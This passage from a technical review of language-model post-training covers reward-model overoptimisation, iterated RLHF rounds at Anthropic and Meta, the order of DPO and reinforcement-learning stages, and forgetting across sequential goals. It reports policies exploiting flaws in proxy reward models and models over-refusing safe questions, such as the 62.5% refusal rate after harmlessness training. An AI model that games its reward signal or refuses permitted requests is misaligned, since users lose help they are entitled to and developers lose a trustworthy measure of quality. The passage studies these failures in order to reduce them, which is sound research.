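The starting policy has a score of zero by definition. A larger $\alpha$ makes the score rise faster, and a larger $\beta$ makes it level off sooner. The formula probably fails very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$.

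With invented values of $\alpha=0.3$ and $\beta=0.1$, the peak is at $d=e^2$, or about 7.4:

| KL divergence | 1 | 25 | 55 | 100 | 225 | 400 | 625 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance $d$ | 1 | 5 | 7.4 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| Gold score | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.01 | −0.55 |

The policy gets most of the benefit by a KL divergence of 25. At 400, it is no better than the model it started from, and beyond that it is worse. A developer who watched only the proxy score would not see this decline, because in these experiments the score kept rising roughly in proportion to $d$. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits the win rates of DPO and related methods.

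Larger proxy reward models had a lower $\beta$ and almost the same $\alpha$, so the policy could move further before its gold score fell. More comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. Training for four epochs on the same comparisons was no better than training for one, but one epoch on four times as many comparisons was substantially better.

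A KL penalty limited how far the policy moved, much as ending the run early would have, but did not raise the gold score the policy reached at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings, but it suggests that a tighter penalty cannot replace a better reward model.

They also used the law to estimate the value of repeated rounds. Suppose that $k$ rounds each cover a distance of $d/k$, with a new reward model each time and the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Adding up the rounds gives

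$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k)$$

This exceeds the score from a single round by $\beta d\log k$. In the example above, a single round to $d=15$ scores 0.44. Covering the same distance in two rounds adds 1.04, and covering it in four adds 2.08, so the second round adds as much as the third and fourth together. The whole gain comes from the $\beta$ term, so fresh rounds reduce the damage from unfamiliar responses but not the loss from noise.

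Gao and colleagues did not run this experiment. Their calculation assumes that distances add up from round to round, so each round has to start where the last one stopped. The calculation also cannot hold for arbitrarily many rounds, because the law breaks down at very short distances.

### Anthropic's weekly rounds

Bai and colleagues repeated reward modelling and reinforcement learning with crowdworkers as the judges. They believed that their reward models became unreliable at high scores because the data contained too few comparisons between very good responses, so they had the best available policy write the responses for the next batch of comparisons. They mixed the new comparisons with all the old ones, trained new reward models on the mixture, and trained new policies against those models. They repeated this about once a week for roughly five weeks. Although they called the method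 "online", they trained a new policy each time instead of continuing to train the previous one.

Reinforcement learning makes a policy's responses less varied, which could have made each week's comparisons narrower than the last. To limit this, the researchers gave the crowdworkers several policies at once, from different rounds and different points in training.

The table shows where the comparisons came from and how often a reward model trained on all three sources agreed with the crowdworkers on held-out pairs from each.

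| Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons | Reward-model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model, 52 billion parameters | 44,000 | 42,000 | 74% |
| Best of several samples, usually 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 | 70% |
| Weekly policies | 22,000 | 0 | 67% |

Better responses are harder to tell apart, so a team that repeats this process should expect lower reward model accuracy on each new batch. The drop from 74% to 67% therefore does not mean that the reward model got worse.

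Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policies from the weekly rounds to those trained on the earlier data alone. Because the later policies also had about 20% more data and better training settings, Bai and colleagues ran a controlled comparison. One policy used the 44,000 helpfulness comparisons from the initial model, and the other used a mixture of the same size, with about 15,000 comparisons from each source. With everything else the same, crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

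This rules out dataset size as the explanation. It does not isolate the effect of the weekly rounds, because a third of the mixture came from best-of-several sampling, which might have produced much of the gain by itself. It also does not show how much each week added. The crowdworkers' ratings fell short of the improvement the reward models predicted, so some overoptimisation remained.

Earlier in the project, many policies gave the same exaggerated answer to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had overoptimised for harmlessness and trained too little for helpfulness. Crowdworkers who tested the model for harm had picked the more harmful of two responses at each turn, so the data contained many examples of what to avoid but few excellent replies to harmful requests. More rounds of the same kind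 could hardly have fixed this. The researchers partly corrected the problem by using more helpfulness prompts, and planned to ask crowdworkers to choose the best response in future.

### Llama 2's five versions

Meta also collected comparisons in weekly batches, eventually gathering about 1.4 million. *Llama 2* explains that Meta collected new comparisons on the latest model's responses before training each new version, because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly when the responses change. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, and produced five successive versions of the chat model, V1 to V5.

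The early versions used only rejection-sampling fine-tuning, with the best reward model available at the time. Meta notes that repeating the rounds brings this method closer to PPO, since each round begins with samples from a newer model.

Training used PPO only after V4. Each run lasted 200 to 400 iterations, with a KL penalty and early stopping based on held-out prompts. An iteration on the 70-billion-parameter model took about 330 seconds, so a run took roughly 18 to 37 hours.

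Meta trained the third version, V3, only on samples from V2. This made the model worse at some tasks, including writing rhyming poems, although it improved overall. For later versions, Meta added the best samples from all earlier rounds. It reports that this fixed the problem and considerably improved performance, but gives no figures.

Between versions, Meta evaluated its models mainly with its latest reward models, because human evaluation was slow and expensive. It kept human evaluation for major versions and added two cheaper checks. First, it used a more general reward model, trained on public datasets, to check whether the in-house scores were drifting away from human preferences, and saw no such drift. Second, it included responses from both the old and the new model in the next batch of comparisons, so that annotators compared the two versions as part of their usual work.

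The chat model's lead over ChatGPT varied across the three kinds of judge. Scored by Meta's own reward models, it overtook ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety after V3. The lead was smaller when GPT-4 judged, though the latest version still won more than 60% of comparisons. It was smallest with human raters, who compared responses to about 4,000 helpfulness prompts. They preferred the 70-billion-parameter model 36% of the time and called a tie 31.5% of the time, which leaves ChatGPT ahead in 32.5%. The prompts differed between these tests, so the gaps do not measure each judge's bias exactly. Even so, progress between versions is less convincing when the only evidence is the reward model that trained them.

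The improvement from V1 to V5 also has several possible causes. Later versions had more prompts, better reward models and a different mix of samples, and V5 used a new algorithm.

### Wolf and colleagues' test of four rounds

Anthropic and Meta each found a schedule that worked, but neither reports systematically testing how a new round should reuse data and models from earlier rounds. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using a simulation similar to that of Gao and colleagues.

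The policy was Pythia-410M, an open model with 410 million parameters, after supervised fine-tuning. The proxy reward models had 70 million parameters in most experiments and 160 million in others. The gold reward model had 7 billion. All the prompts came from AlpacaFarm, a public collection of instructions for simulating human feedback.

In each round, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model labelled the better one. The researchers trained a new proxy on the labels for five epochs, then ran 6,000 steps of PPO with a very weak KL penalty. Every 300 steps, they scored the policy on 2,000 held-out prompts. They ran four rounds per configuration, using eight random seeds for all but one configuration. They used four seeds for the configuration that combined the latest data, the latest reward model and a restart from the supervised checkpoint. Each seed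 took about 35 hours on one A100 GPU, plus 18 hours of scoring by the gold model.

They varied three design choices:

| Design choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Preference data | Latest round only; all rounds together; a sample from all rounds, kept to the size of one |
| Reward model | Latest only; average score of all so far; lowest score of any so far; a single model with averaged weights |
| Starting policy | Supervised checkpoint; last round's policy; a point between last round's starting and final weights |

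**Preference data.** Training on all the comparisons collected so far gave the best gold scores, with the clearest advantage at KL divergences of 50 to 200. The two options that needed less compute performed about as well as each other. All three did far better than the first round, when the gold score collapsed, becoming negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds, the gold score stayed positive even at high divergences.

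The results separate the benefit of newer data from the benefit of more data. The option that used only the latest data had 1,000 comparisons in the fourth round, as in the first, so its improvement came from comparing responses closer to those the policy was now generating, not from having more comparisons. Keeping the old comparisons as well improved results further by adding data, but training the reward model then takes more compute with every round.

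Combining old and new reward models brought little benefit when the models had 70 million parameters. Averaging their scores meant running every model during reinforcement learning, but it was not significantly better than using the latest one alone. With 160 million parameters, using either the average or the lowest score gave substantially better results, which by the fourth round came close to those from pooling all the data.

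Taking the lowest score is cautious because a response scores well only if every reward model gives it a high score. The policy therefore gains less from exploiting a flaw in one reward model. The rule still fails if all the reward models share the flaw.

Restarting the policy from the supervised checkpoint in every round was the most robust choice, and continuing from the last round's policy was the worst. The continued runs overoptimised in the first two rounds and never recovered, with average gold scores no higher than zero in the third and fourth. Matching runs that also sampled their data from all rounds, but restarted from the supervised checkpoint, improved in every round.

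Wolf and colleagues link the failure to a loss of variety. A policy that has trained for a long time concentrates its probability on a few kinds of response. It then rarely produces the better alternatives that a corrected reward model could reinforce. Improving the reward model does not immediately repair a policy that has already learned to exploit the old one. (Some alternating schedules use an offline stage for this purpose.)

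The intermediate option set the new starting weights to

$$\theta_k^{\mathrm{init}}=(1-\eta)\,\theta_{k-1}^{\mathrm{init}}+\eta\,\theta_{k-1}$$

where $\theta_{k-1}^{\mathrm{init}}$ and $\theta_{k-1}$ are the weights at the start and end of the previous round. An $\eta$ of 1 continues from the last policy, and smaller values go part of the way back. This improved steadily on average, and by more with the larger reward model, but it did not rescue the seeds that had overoptimised badly. The researchers suggest that it might match or overtake a full restart if given more rounds.

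The case against continuing from the previous round's policy is weaker for a developer who stops each round before the policy is overoptimised. In these runs, each round trained the policy for a fixed number of steps, long enough to overoptimise it, and the next round started from that policy. Wolf and colleagues stress early stopping for anyone who does not restart. A full restart also has a drawback, because each round has to relearn what the last one learned.

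Gains became small after about three rounds for most methods. Some overoptimisation remained after the fourth round under every design, and average scores understated it. In every round, the full distributions of proxy and gold scores drifted apart again at high KL divergences. The slowdown resembles the $\log k$ pattern in the earlier calculation, although the best schedule here restarted each time and so did not meet that calculation's assumptions. Four rounds are also too few to distinguish a plateau from slow improvement.

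### From small models to large ones

The two industrial schedules support the main recommendations at a much larger scale. Anthropic, with a 52-billion-parameter model, and Meta, with models of up to 70 billion, both kept their old comparisons. Both also appear to have started each new version afresh. Bai and colleagues state that they retrained a new model in each round, and *Llama 2* mentions "always starting from the base model on each new RLHF version". Their success shows that this combination can work in large models, but not that it is better than the alternatives, since neither team reports results for those.

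Policy size may matter less than expected. When Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. The larger policy started from a higher score and gained less. They tested only those two sizes, and both are larger than the policy Wolf and colleagues used.

The small size of the reward models is a greater obstacle to generalising. Increasing them from 70 million to 160 million parameters was enough to make combined reward models competitive with pooled data, but even the larger size is far smaller than a reward model with tens of billions of parameters. Larger reward models also overoptimise less, which should make it safer to continue from the last policy. The ranking of the three starting policies could therefore change with scale.

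The advantage of pooling data may come from the small batches. Each round had only 1,000 comparisons, below the threshold of about 2,000 that Gao and colleagues had found in their own setting, and pooling four rounds would have raised the total to 4,000. A developer with 100,000 comparisons per round would already be above that threshold without pooling.

More recent evidence suggests that extra data keeps some of its value at larger scales. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score reached grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. This growth is slow, since 500 times as much data raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ only from 2.5 to 3.6, but the gain from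 each fourfold increase in data shrinks gradually. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 4,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by 0.25, and going from 100,000 to 400,000 raises it by 0.20. If the law holds for repeated schedules, keeping the comparisons from four rounds is worth nearly as much to a large developer as to a small one.

That condition is serious because the theory behind the law assumes that developers choose which responses to compare without knowing anything about their rewards. In repeated rounds, they deliberately compare responses from a policy already trained for high reward. Aouad and colleagues leave that case to future work. Their experiments also selected or reweighted samples from a fixed policy rather than training a new one, so they cannot show whether an overoptimised policy recovers.

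Results from small models can also be misleading in ways that these simulations do not measure. Bai and colleagues found that preference training lowered their smaller models' scores on standard language tests, while models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when tested without examples in the prompt. They therefore warn against extrapolating from small models. A gold reward model also only approximates human judgement. Human labellers sometimes choose a response that merely looks right, and more rounds of training on such labels would reinforce that error even if the proxy matched the labellers perfectly.

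The finding that gains level off after three rounds is the hardest result to apply to other training setups. The number depends on how many comparisons each round collects, how good the reward model is and how far the policy moves before the reward model is updated. A team that updates its reward model every few hundred policy updates could see gains level off after a very different number of rounds than a team that does so once a month.

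## Choosing the order when each method is used once

A developer who plans one DPO stage and one reinforcement-learning stage has to decide which comes first, and published recipes differ. RLHF Book's *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* lists Tülu 3, a 2024 open recipe, as running DPO before reinforcement learning (D-R in the earlier notation), while Meta's Llama 4 used the opposite order (R-D). There are plausible arguments for both orders, but few teams have tried both on the same model.

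### When the order makes no difference

The order has no effect in an ideal case where both stages reach their exact optimum, their rewards are fixed, and each stage uses its own starting checkpoint as the reference. One stage multiplies the probability of each response by $\exp(r_1/\beta_1)$ and the other by $\exp(r_2/\beta_2)$, with a rescaling after each, so the final probabilities are the same in either order.

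Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* for a family of direct methods that includes DPO and IPO (identity preference optimisation, which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one). They tested it, mainly with IPO, by splitting UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, into nine sources and training models on three, six or nine of them in sequence. For each held-out pair, they measured the gap between the log-probabilities of the better and worse response. Changing the order of the sources altered these gaps by at most twice as much as rerunning the same order with a new random seed. This was an easy test, though, because every stage used the same method and the preferences in all nine sources favoured good answers in general.

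Real schedules break the conditions of the proof. DPO may have no exact optimum. If a pair always carries the same label, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so the result depends on when the developer stops training. Reinforcement learning trains on answers sampled from the current policy, so an answer that the previous stage made very unlikely may never be sampled.

The reference policy matters too. If the second stage keeps the SFT model as its reference, its exact optimum is the SFT model tilted by the second reward alone, so the first stage has no effect on that optimum. Real runs stop short of it, so the first stage still affects the result by determining where the second one starts.

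### Easy pairs for DPO, hard prompts for PPO

DPO generates no text during training, so it takes less compute than PPO and is a natural choice for the easier data. Gou and Nguyen (2024), in *Mixed Preference Optimization*, built a D-R schedule on this idea. Their SFT model, based on Llama 2 7B, generated two responses to each prompt, and a reward model scored both. Prompts whose two scores differed by more than a threshold counted as easy, and the rest as hard. They trained DPO on the easy pairs and then ran PPO on the hard prompts, using the DPO model as both the starting point and the reference.

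The split is meant to keep unreliable labels away from DPO. In more than half of the pairs in HH-RLHF, the comparison dataset Bai and colleagues released, the two responses' scores differed by less than one point, and the reward model was least accurate on pairs like these. DPO trains on doubtful labels as readily as on clear ones, but PPO can use hard prompts without labelled pairs. When Gou and Nguyen trained the two methods separately, DPO scored slightly higher with only the easy pairs (1.907) than with all 80,000 (1.859), while PPO did better with all the prompts.

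(The paper gives the size of the easy set as 20,000 prompts at a threshold of 1 and 40,000 at a threshold of 2. A higher threshold can only shrink the easy set, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.)

The table shows the average reward on test prompts from HH-RLHF and from TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts to summarise.

| Training after SFT | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.938 | 1.108 |
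| DPO on the original human-labelled pairs | 1.499 | 2.911 |
| DPO on new samples from the SFT model | 1.859 | 2.816 |
| PPO | 2.513 | 3.460 |
| DPO then PPO, threshold of 2 | 2.22 | 3.569 |
| DPO then PPO, threshold of 1 | 2.801 | 3.784 |

The combined schedule beat either method alone on both datasets with a threshold of 1, but it did worse than PPO on HH-RLHF with a threshold of 2, so the threshold needs tuning.

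The same reward model trained the policies and scored them, so a higher score could reflect overoptimisation. Comparisons by other judges support the result. GPT-4 preferred the combined model to PPO by 38.6% to 22.4% on HH-RLHF and by 64.0% to 9.4% on TL;DR, with ties making up the rest. Three human experts preferred it by 62.0% to 18.7% on 50 helpfulness prompts, but called a tie 78% of the time on 50 harmlessness prompts.

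Gou and Nguyen also reversed the order, running PPO on the hard prompts and then DPO on the easy pairs. They tested both orders with two choices of reference:

| Schedule on HH-RLHF | Reference from the first stage | SFT model as reference |
|---|---|---|
| DPO then PPO | 2.80 | 1.915 |
| PPO then DPO | 2.32 | 1.88 |

In the first column, running DPO first scores much higher than running PPO first. In the second column, the two orders score almost the same, and both score below PPO alone. In these results, the choice of reference model mattered more than the order, and DPO-first had an advantage only when PPO used the DPO model as its reference.

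A looser penalty may explain some of that advantage, as with a reference that resets between rounds, because the penalty in PPO after DPO applies only to movement away from the DPO model.

The reversed schedule was also at a disadvantage because its DPO pairs came from the SFT model and, unless the researchers sampled new ones, were out of date by the time PPO had finished. A developer who ran PPO first and then collected fresh pairs from the resulting model might do better. The experiment is good evidence for this particular division of labour but weaker evidence about order in general.

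### Olmo 3 and the better starting point

*Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its open models, describes a larger D-R schedule. The developers trained the reasoning models with supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million examples, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts. The last stage mostly used verifiable rewards. Mathematics answers had to match the reference, code had to pass tests, and responses to precise instructions had to satisfy every constraint. About a fifth of the prompts were general chat, and for these the developers mostly used a language model to judge the responses.

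The developers had found that more supervised training on answers from Qwen3 32B, a strong open model, made their own model worse. For the DPO stage, they instead used those answers as the chosen responses and paired each with an answer to the same prompt from Qwen3 0.6B, a far weaker model. Training on the contrast between the two answers improved their model. The developers needed neither human labels nor a reward model because they assumed that the larger model's answer was better.

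They also report that reinforcement learning, the final stage, brought larger gains when it started from the DPO checkpoint than from the supervised one. This is direct evidence that a DPO stage can prepare a model for reinforcement learning. It doesn't show that DPO should come before reinforcement learning rather than after it, because the alternative had no DPO stage. The DPO stage also introduced new data from a stronger model, which may account for part of the benefit.

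The way these runs learn suggests why the starting point matters. Olmo 3's algorithm builds on GRPO, in which a group of responses that all succeed or all fail contributes no gradient. For a policy that solves a problem with probability $p$, a group of $G$ responses contains both successes and failures with probability

$$1-p^G-(1-p)^G$$

If the policy has a 1% chance of solving a problem, 8% of its groups of eight responses are useful. If an earlier stage raises that chance to 5%, 34% are. A modest improvement before reinforcement learning can therefore make hard problems much more useful for training. Generation also uses most of the compute. The 32-billion-parameter run used 20 nodes of GPUs to generate responses and only 8 to train on them.

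The developers released one version of the 32-billion-parameter model after 750 steps of reinforcement learning and another after 2,300. The two versions' scores show how this training affected the gains from DPO.

| Test | SFT | DPO | 750 RL steps | 2,300 RL steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
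| IFEval (precise instructions) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

The model kept its gains in mathematics and coding, and most of them grew. Its 9.5-point gain on AlpacaEval disappeared, returning its score to exactly what it had been after supervised training. Noise is an unlikely explanation, because repeated evaluations of one model on this test typically differ by little more than a point. The loss isn't inevitable, since the smaller 7-billion-parameter model kept its AlpacaEval gain, with its score rising from 43.9 to 50.6 and then 52.1.

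Olmo 3's final stage had no KL penalty, so nothing held the policy near the DPO model. This is the opposite of Gou and Nguyen's design. The developers dropped the penalty to allow larger updates and report that this caused no overoptimisation or instability. But a team that runs DPO first to improve conversation should check whether the improvement lasts through the later stages. If it doesn't, the team could add a penalty, put more chat prompts in the last stage, or move DPO to the end.

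### Llama 4 and room to explore

Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) describes training Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters, with light supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then online reinforcement learning, then light DPO. According to the announcement, SFT and DPO can "over-constrain" a model, so that it explores less during reinforcement learning and ends up less accurate, particularly in reasoning, coding and mathematics.

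The group calculation shows how this could happen even when the early stages do no visible harm. Suppose two starting policies each solve half of the training problems on average. The first has a 50% chance on every problem, so 99% of its groups of eight contain both successes and failures. The second always solves one half of the problems and never solves the other, so none of its groups contain both. A method such as GRPO can learn a lot from the first policy but nothing from the second. Anyone choosing a checkpoint for reinforcement learning should therefore sample several answers per problem and check how the successes are spread across problems.

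Meta kept the early supervised stage light by using Llama models to judge the examples and removing more than half as too easy. For the much larger Llama 4 Behemoth, it removed 95%. During reinforcement learning, Meta repeatedly filtered the prompts with the current model, keeping those of medium or high difficulty. The final DPO stage dealt with "corner cases" in response quality, and Meta credits it with balancing intelligence against conversational ability.

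The announcement reports no experiment that changed only the order of the stages, and no scores after each stage. Meta's previous recipe, for Llama 3, had no online reinforcement learning in its final form, and Llama 4 also had a new architecture, new data and new prompt filtering, so Llama 4's benchmark results can't be attributed to the order of its stages. The claim about exploration is best read as an experienced team's judgement, made in a product announcement.

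*Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) provides some indirect support. The researchers lowered the learning rate of supervised fine-tuning from $2\times10^{-5}$ to $5\times10^{-6}$ for a Llama 3 base model and to $1\times10^{-6}$ for Mistral, and left the later preference stage unchanged. The supervised models improved moderately, and the improvement was much larger after DPO or SimPO (a variant that needs no reference policy). Gentler supervised fine-tuning can evidently let the next stage improve the model more. But both preference methods were offline, so the result doesn't test Meta's claim about exploration in online reinforcement learning.

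Olmo 3's results seem to contradict Meta's account, since the model had a heavy supervised stage and still gained from DPO before reinforcement learning. The two are easier to reconcile if the amount and content of early training matter more than which method is used. Olmo 3's DPO pairs contrasted strong reasoning with weak reasoning, which should raise the model's chance of solving hard problems. Pairs that reward a house style would raise that chance less and might narrow the range of answers. Olmo 3's developers also got the best results from DPO when they stopped it early.

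When the last stage relies on verifiable rewards, the better-documented choice is to run a short DPO stage first and check the spread of successes before moving on. The argument for running DPO last is strongest when the aim is to repair tone or formatting after reinforcement learning. Gou and Nguyen's reversed schedule does not rule out this use, because its final DPO stage trained on the whole easy set rather than only a few corner cases.

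### When the second stage has a different goal

So far, both stages have had much the same goal. Many developers instead give each stage a different goal, such as helpfulness and then safety. Training for the second goal can undo progress on the first.

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* with two DPO stages on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, here about 1% of the total. They took two goals from each of four preference datasets and trained on them in both orders, resetting the reference model to the latest checkpoint before the second stage.

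Their accuracy measure is the share of held-out pairs on which training has moved the model towards the chosen response, compared with the original model. A score of 50% is neutral.

| Dataset and order of goals | First goal after stage 1 | First goal after stage 2 | Second goal after stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: harmless, helpful | 67.0 | 61.4 | 57.8 |
| HH-RLHF: helpful, harmless | 66.1 | 55.4 | 59.7 |
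| HelpSteer2: verbosity, coherence | 86.1 | 80.1 | 59.8 |
| HelpSteer2: coherence, verbosity | 66.0 | 57.0 | 83.9 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: harmless, helpful | 95.6 | 95.9 | 58.7 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: helpful, harmless | 67.3 | 57.4 | 95.4 |
| UltraFeedback: instructions, honesty | 85.1 | 87.8 | 86.0 |
| UltraFeedback: honesty, instructions | 82.4 | 84.1 | 87.9 |

The second stage lowered performance on the first goal by 6 to 11 points in five of the eight runs, but never erased all of the first stage's gain. Harmlessness in PKU-SafeRLHF, where the training signal was very strong, was unaffected. In UltraFeedback, the second stage also improved performance on the first goal. The two goals there overlap so much that training on instruction following alone had already raised honesty to 84.3%.

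The two orders produced finished models that scored within 4 points of each other on each goal. In HH-RLHF, for example, when helpfulness was trained first, it fell from 66.1% after its own stage to 55.4% after the second, but it reached only 57.8% when trained second. Most of the apparent forgetting therefore seems to come from combining two conflicting goals, which affects both orders. The conflict was already clear when training for harmlessness alone lowered helpfulness to 38.1%.

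The average margin can rise even as a model gets worse on many preference pairs. When harmlessness training followed helpfulness training on PKU-SafeRLHF, the average margin on helpfulness pairs doubled but accuracy on them fell by 10 points, so large gains on some pairs outweighed losses on many others. On HH-RLHF, the same order hurt performance most on the helpfulness pairs where the model had been most confident.

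Bhandari and colleagues also looked for a direct conflict between the two goals by comparing their gradients. The gradients were almost at right angles in every run, with cosines between −0.007 and 0.028. They conclude that direct opposition is probably not the main cause, and suggest drift or uneven signal strength instead. This evidence is fairly weak, as they partly acknowledge. Gradients with 84 million components and a lot of sampling noise tend to be nearly perpendicular anyway, and a slight opposition could still add up over hundreds of updates.

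The mild losses in the table were measured using the log-probabilities of existing responses, not responses the model generated, so they may not match what a user would notice.

### A loss that protects the first goal

Forgetting can look much worse in generated answers. *Sequential Preference Optimization* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 2 models for helpfulness and then for harmlessness, using data altered to make the goals conflict, for instance by adding refusals that were harmless but unhelpful. After one epoch of ordinary DPO for harmlessness, the 7-billion-parameter model refused 62.5% of 200 safe questions.

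Their method, SPO, adds a constraint to the second stage: the average reward for the first goal must stay above a threshold. Solving the constrained problem gives the optimum

$$\pi_2^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_1(y\mid x)\exp\!\Big(\frac{\alpha R_1(x,y)+R_2(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $\pi_1$ is the policy after the first stage, $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the rewards for the two goals, and $\alpha$ sets how much the first goal still counts. Ordinary DPO is the case $\alpha=0$. No reward model is necessary, because the first stage already contains $R_1$ in the form $\beta\log(\pi_1/\pi_0)$, with $\pi_0$ the SFT model. Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry formula gives

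$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\beta m_2-\alpha\beta m_1)\big]$$

Here $m_2$ is the usual DPO margin, measured against $\pi_1$, and the new term $m_1$ is the same pair's margin from the first stage. $m_1$ is positive if the first stage favoured the response that is now chosen and negative if it favoured the one now rejected.

This gives less weight to pairs on which the goals disagree. Each pair's gradient has the weight $\sigma(\alpha\beta m_1-\beta m_2)$. With $\alpha=\beta=0.1$, the values Lou and colleagues used, the weight at the start of the second stage is 0.62 for a pair with $m_1=50$ and 0.38 for a pair with $m_1=-50$. Since $m_1$ doesn't change during the second stage, developers can compute it once and store it. With more than two goals, the loss includes a similar term for each earlier stage.

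GPT-4 compared the answers of models trained with SPO and with ordinary sequential DPO. The figures are SPO's win rates in per cent.

| Test | 7B, helpfulness first | 13B, helpfulness first | 7B, harmlessness first |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, helpful | 81.5 | 81.5 | 53.1 |
| AlpacaEval | 78.0 | 81.5 | 56.3 |
| HH-RLHF, harmless | 41.9 | 57.5 | 76.9 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, harmless | 40.5 | 54.3 | 76.2 |

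The first two columns use the altered data and the last uses the original. In each column, SPO's biggest advantage is on whichever goal came first, as intended. The 7B model in the first column lost some harmlessness in exchange. The 13B model did not, because ordinary DPO had overfitted so badly that its answers were harmless and extremely simple.

A small amount of protection went a long way. These are the average rewards for the 7B model after the second stage, according to separate reward models for the two goals:

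| $\alpha$ | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (first goal) | 1.42 | 6.53 | 6.82 | 6.93 | 7.13 |
| Harmlessness (second goal) | 2.29 | 1.30 | 1.18 | 0.22 | −1.42 |

Setting $\alpha$ to 0.05 recovered most of the helpfulness and lowered harmlessness by about one point. Higher values added little more helpfulness and reduced harmlessness considerably.

Lou and colleagues also built an artificial test with four goals, each to include a particular marker in the response. After four stages of ordinary DPO, the model included the fourth marker in 99.7% of responses and the first three in 10.7%, 1.3% and 0%. With SPO, it included the four markers in 98.0%, 77.7%, 64.7% and 83.3% of responses, and half of the responses contained all four.

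The theory at the start of this section does not predict that collapse. In each stage, the markers for the other goals appeared equally often in chosen and rejected responses, so exact optimisation would have kept all four. Real training changed behaviour that the labels neither favoured nor penalised. Tamine and colleagues measured small order effects, but on compatible data and fixed responses, so their results do not rule out such a collapse. A developer with several goals should test generated answers on every earlier goal after each stage.

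### Going back to supervised training, or training goals apart

Some newer schedules don't fit either D-R or R-D. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a small model that again went through DPO before reinforcement learning, but with more stages: distillation from another model's outputs, DPO, two runs of reinforcement learning, another supervised stage, and a third run of reinforcement learning. The developers returned to supervised training to extend the model's context and train it to reason for longer, because they considered it more efficient for this. They started the last run from the averaged weights of several checkpoints. They also doubled the length limit in their evaluations at that point, so comparing scores from before and after the change doesn't isolate the effect of the extra stages.

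Lambert divides the work similarly in a course discussion. He calls supervised fine-tuning the foundation and says the model then learns much more through reinforcement learning, on harder problems and in the software it will use once deployed.

Another option is to train a separate specialist for each goal from the same checkpoint and combine them at the end, so that no goal comes last. The simplest way to combine them is to average their weights, but when Lou and colleagues merged a helpful model with a harmless one this way, the harmless one dominated. SPO beat the merged model in 79.0% of comparisons on AlpacaEval but only 41.2% on harmlessness. They suggest that harmless behaviour, such as refusing, follows simpler patterns and so survives merging more easily.

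Multi-teacher on-policy distillation combines the specialists through their outputs instead. A single student model writes a response, and the specialist for that kind of prompt supplies its own probabilities for every next token along the way. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{k(x)}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

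where $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $y_{<t}$ is the response so far and $k(x)$ is the specialist assigned to prompt $x$. The student gets feedback on its own mistakes, and on every token instead of once per response. Because each batch can mix prompts for all the goals, the student never spends a whole stage on one goal while neglecting the rest.

Distilling separate specialists into one student removes the need to train the goals in a particular order. Each specialist still needs its own training schedule, though, and if it is trained with both DPO and reinforcement learning, the developer must choose which to run first. The developer also has to decide which specialist handles a prompt that involves two goals, such as a medical question that needs both detail and caution. Distillation cannot settle that conflict, because the student learns to answer as the chosen specialist does.

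## Alternating between the two kinds of stage

A developer who has run DPO and then reinforcement learning can run both again, usually with new responses. Few published recipes use this alternating schedule (D-R-D-R in the earlier notation). The clearest case is Cohere's *Command A* (2025), a technical report on a 111-billion-parameter model built for business use.

### The last phase of Command A

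Cohere first trained a general instruction-following model. It then trained six specialists from that model, in areas such as code, mathematics and safety, and averaged their weights into a single model. Starting from the averaged model, it trained specialists again, this time on preferences and rewards, and averaged those too. It then alternated between the two kinds of stage in a phase called polishing, which is meant to repair damage from the averaging and bring the model's tone and style closer to what people prefer.

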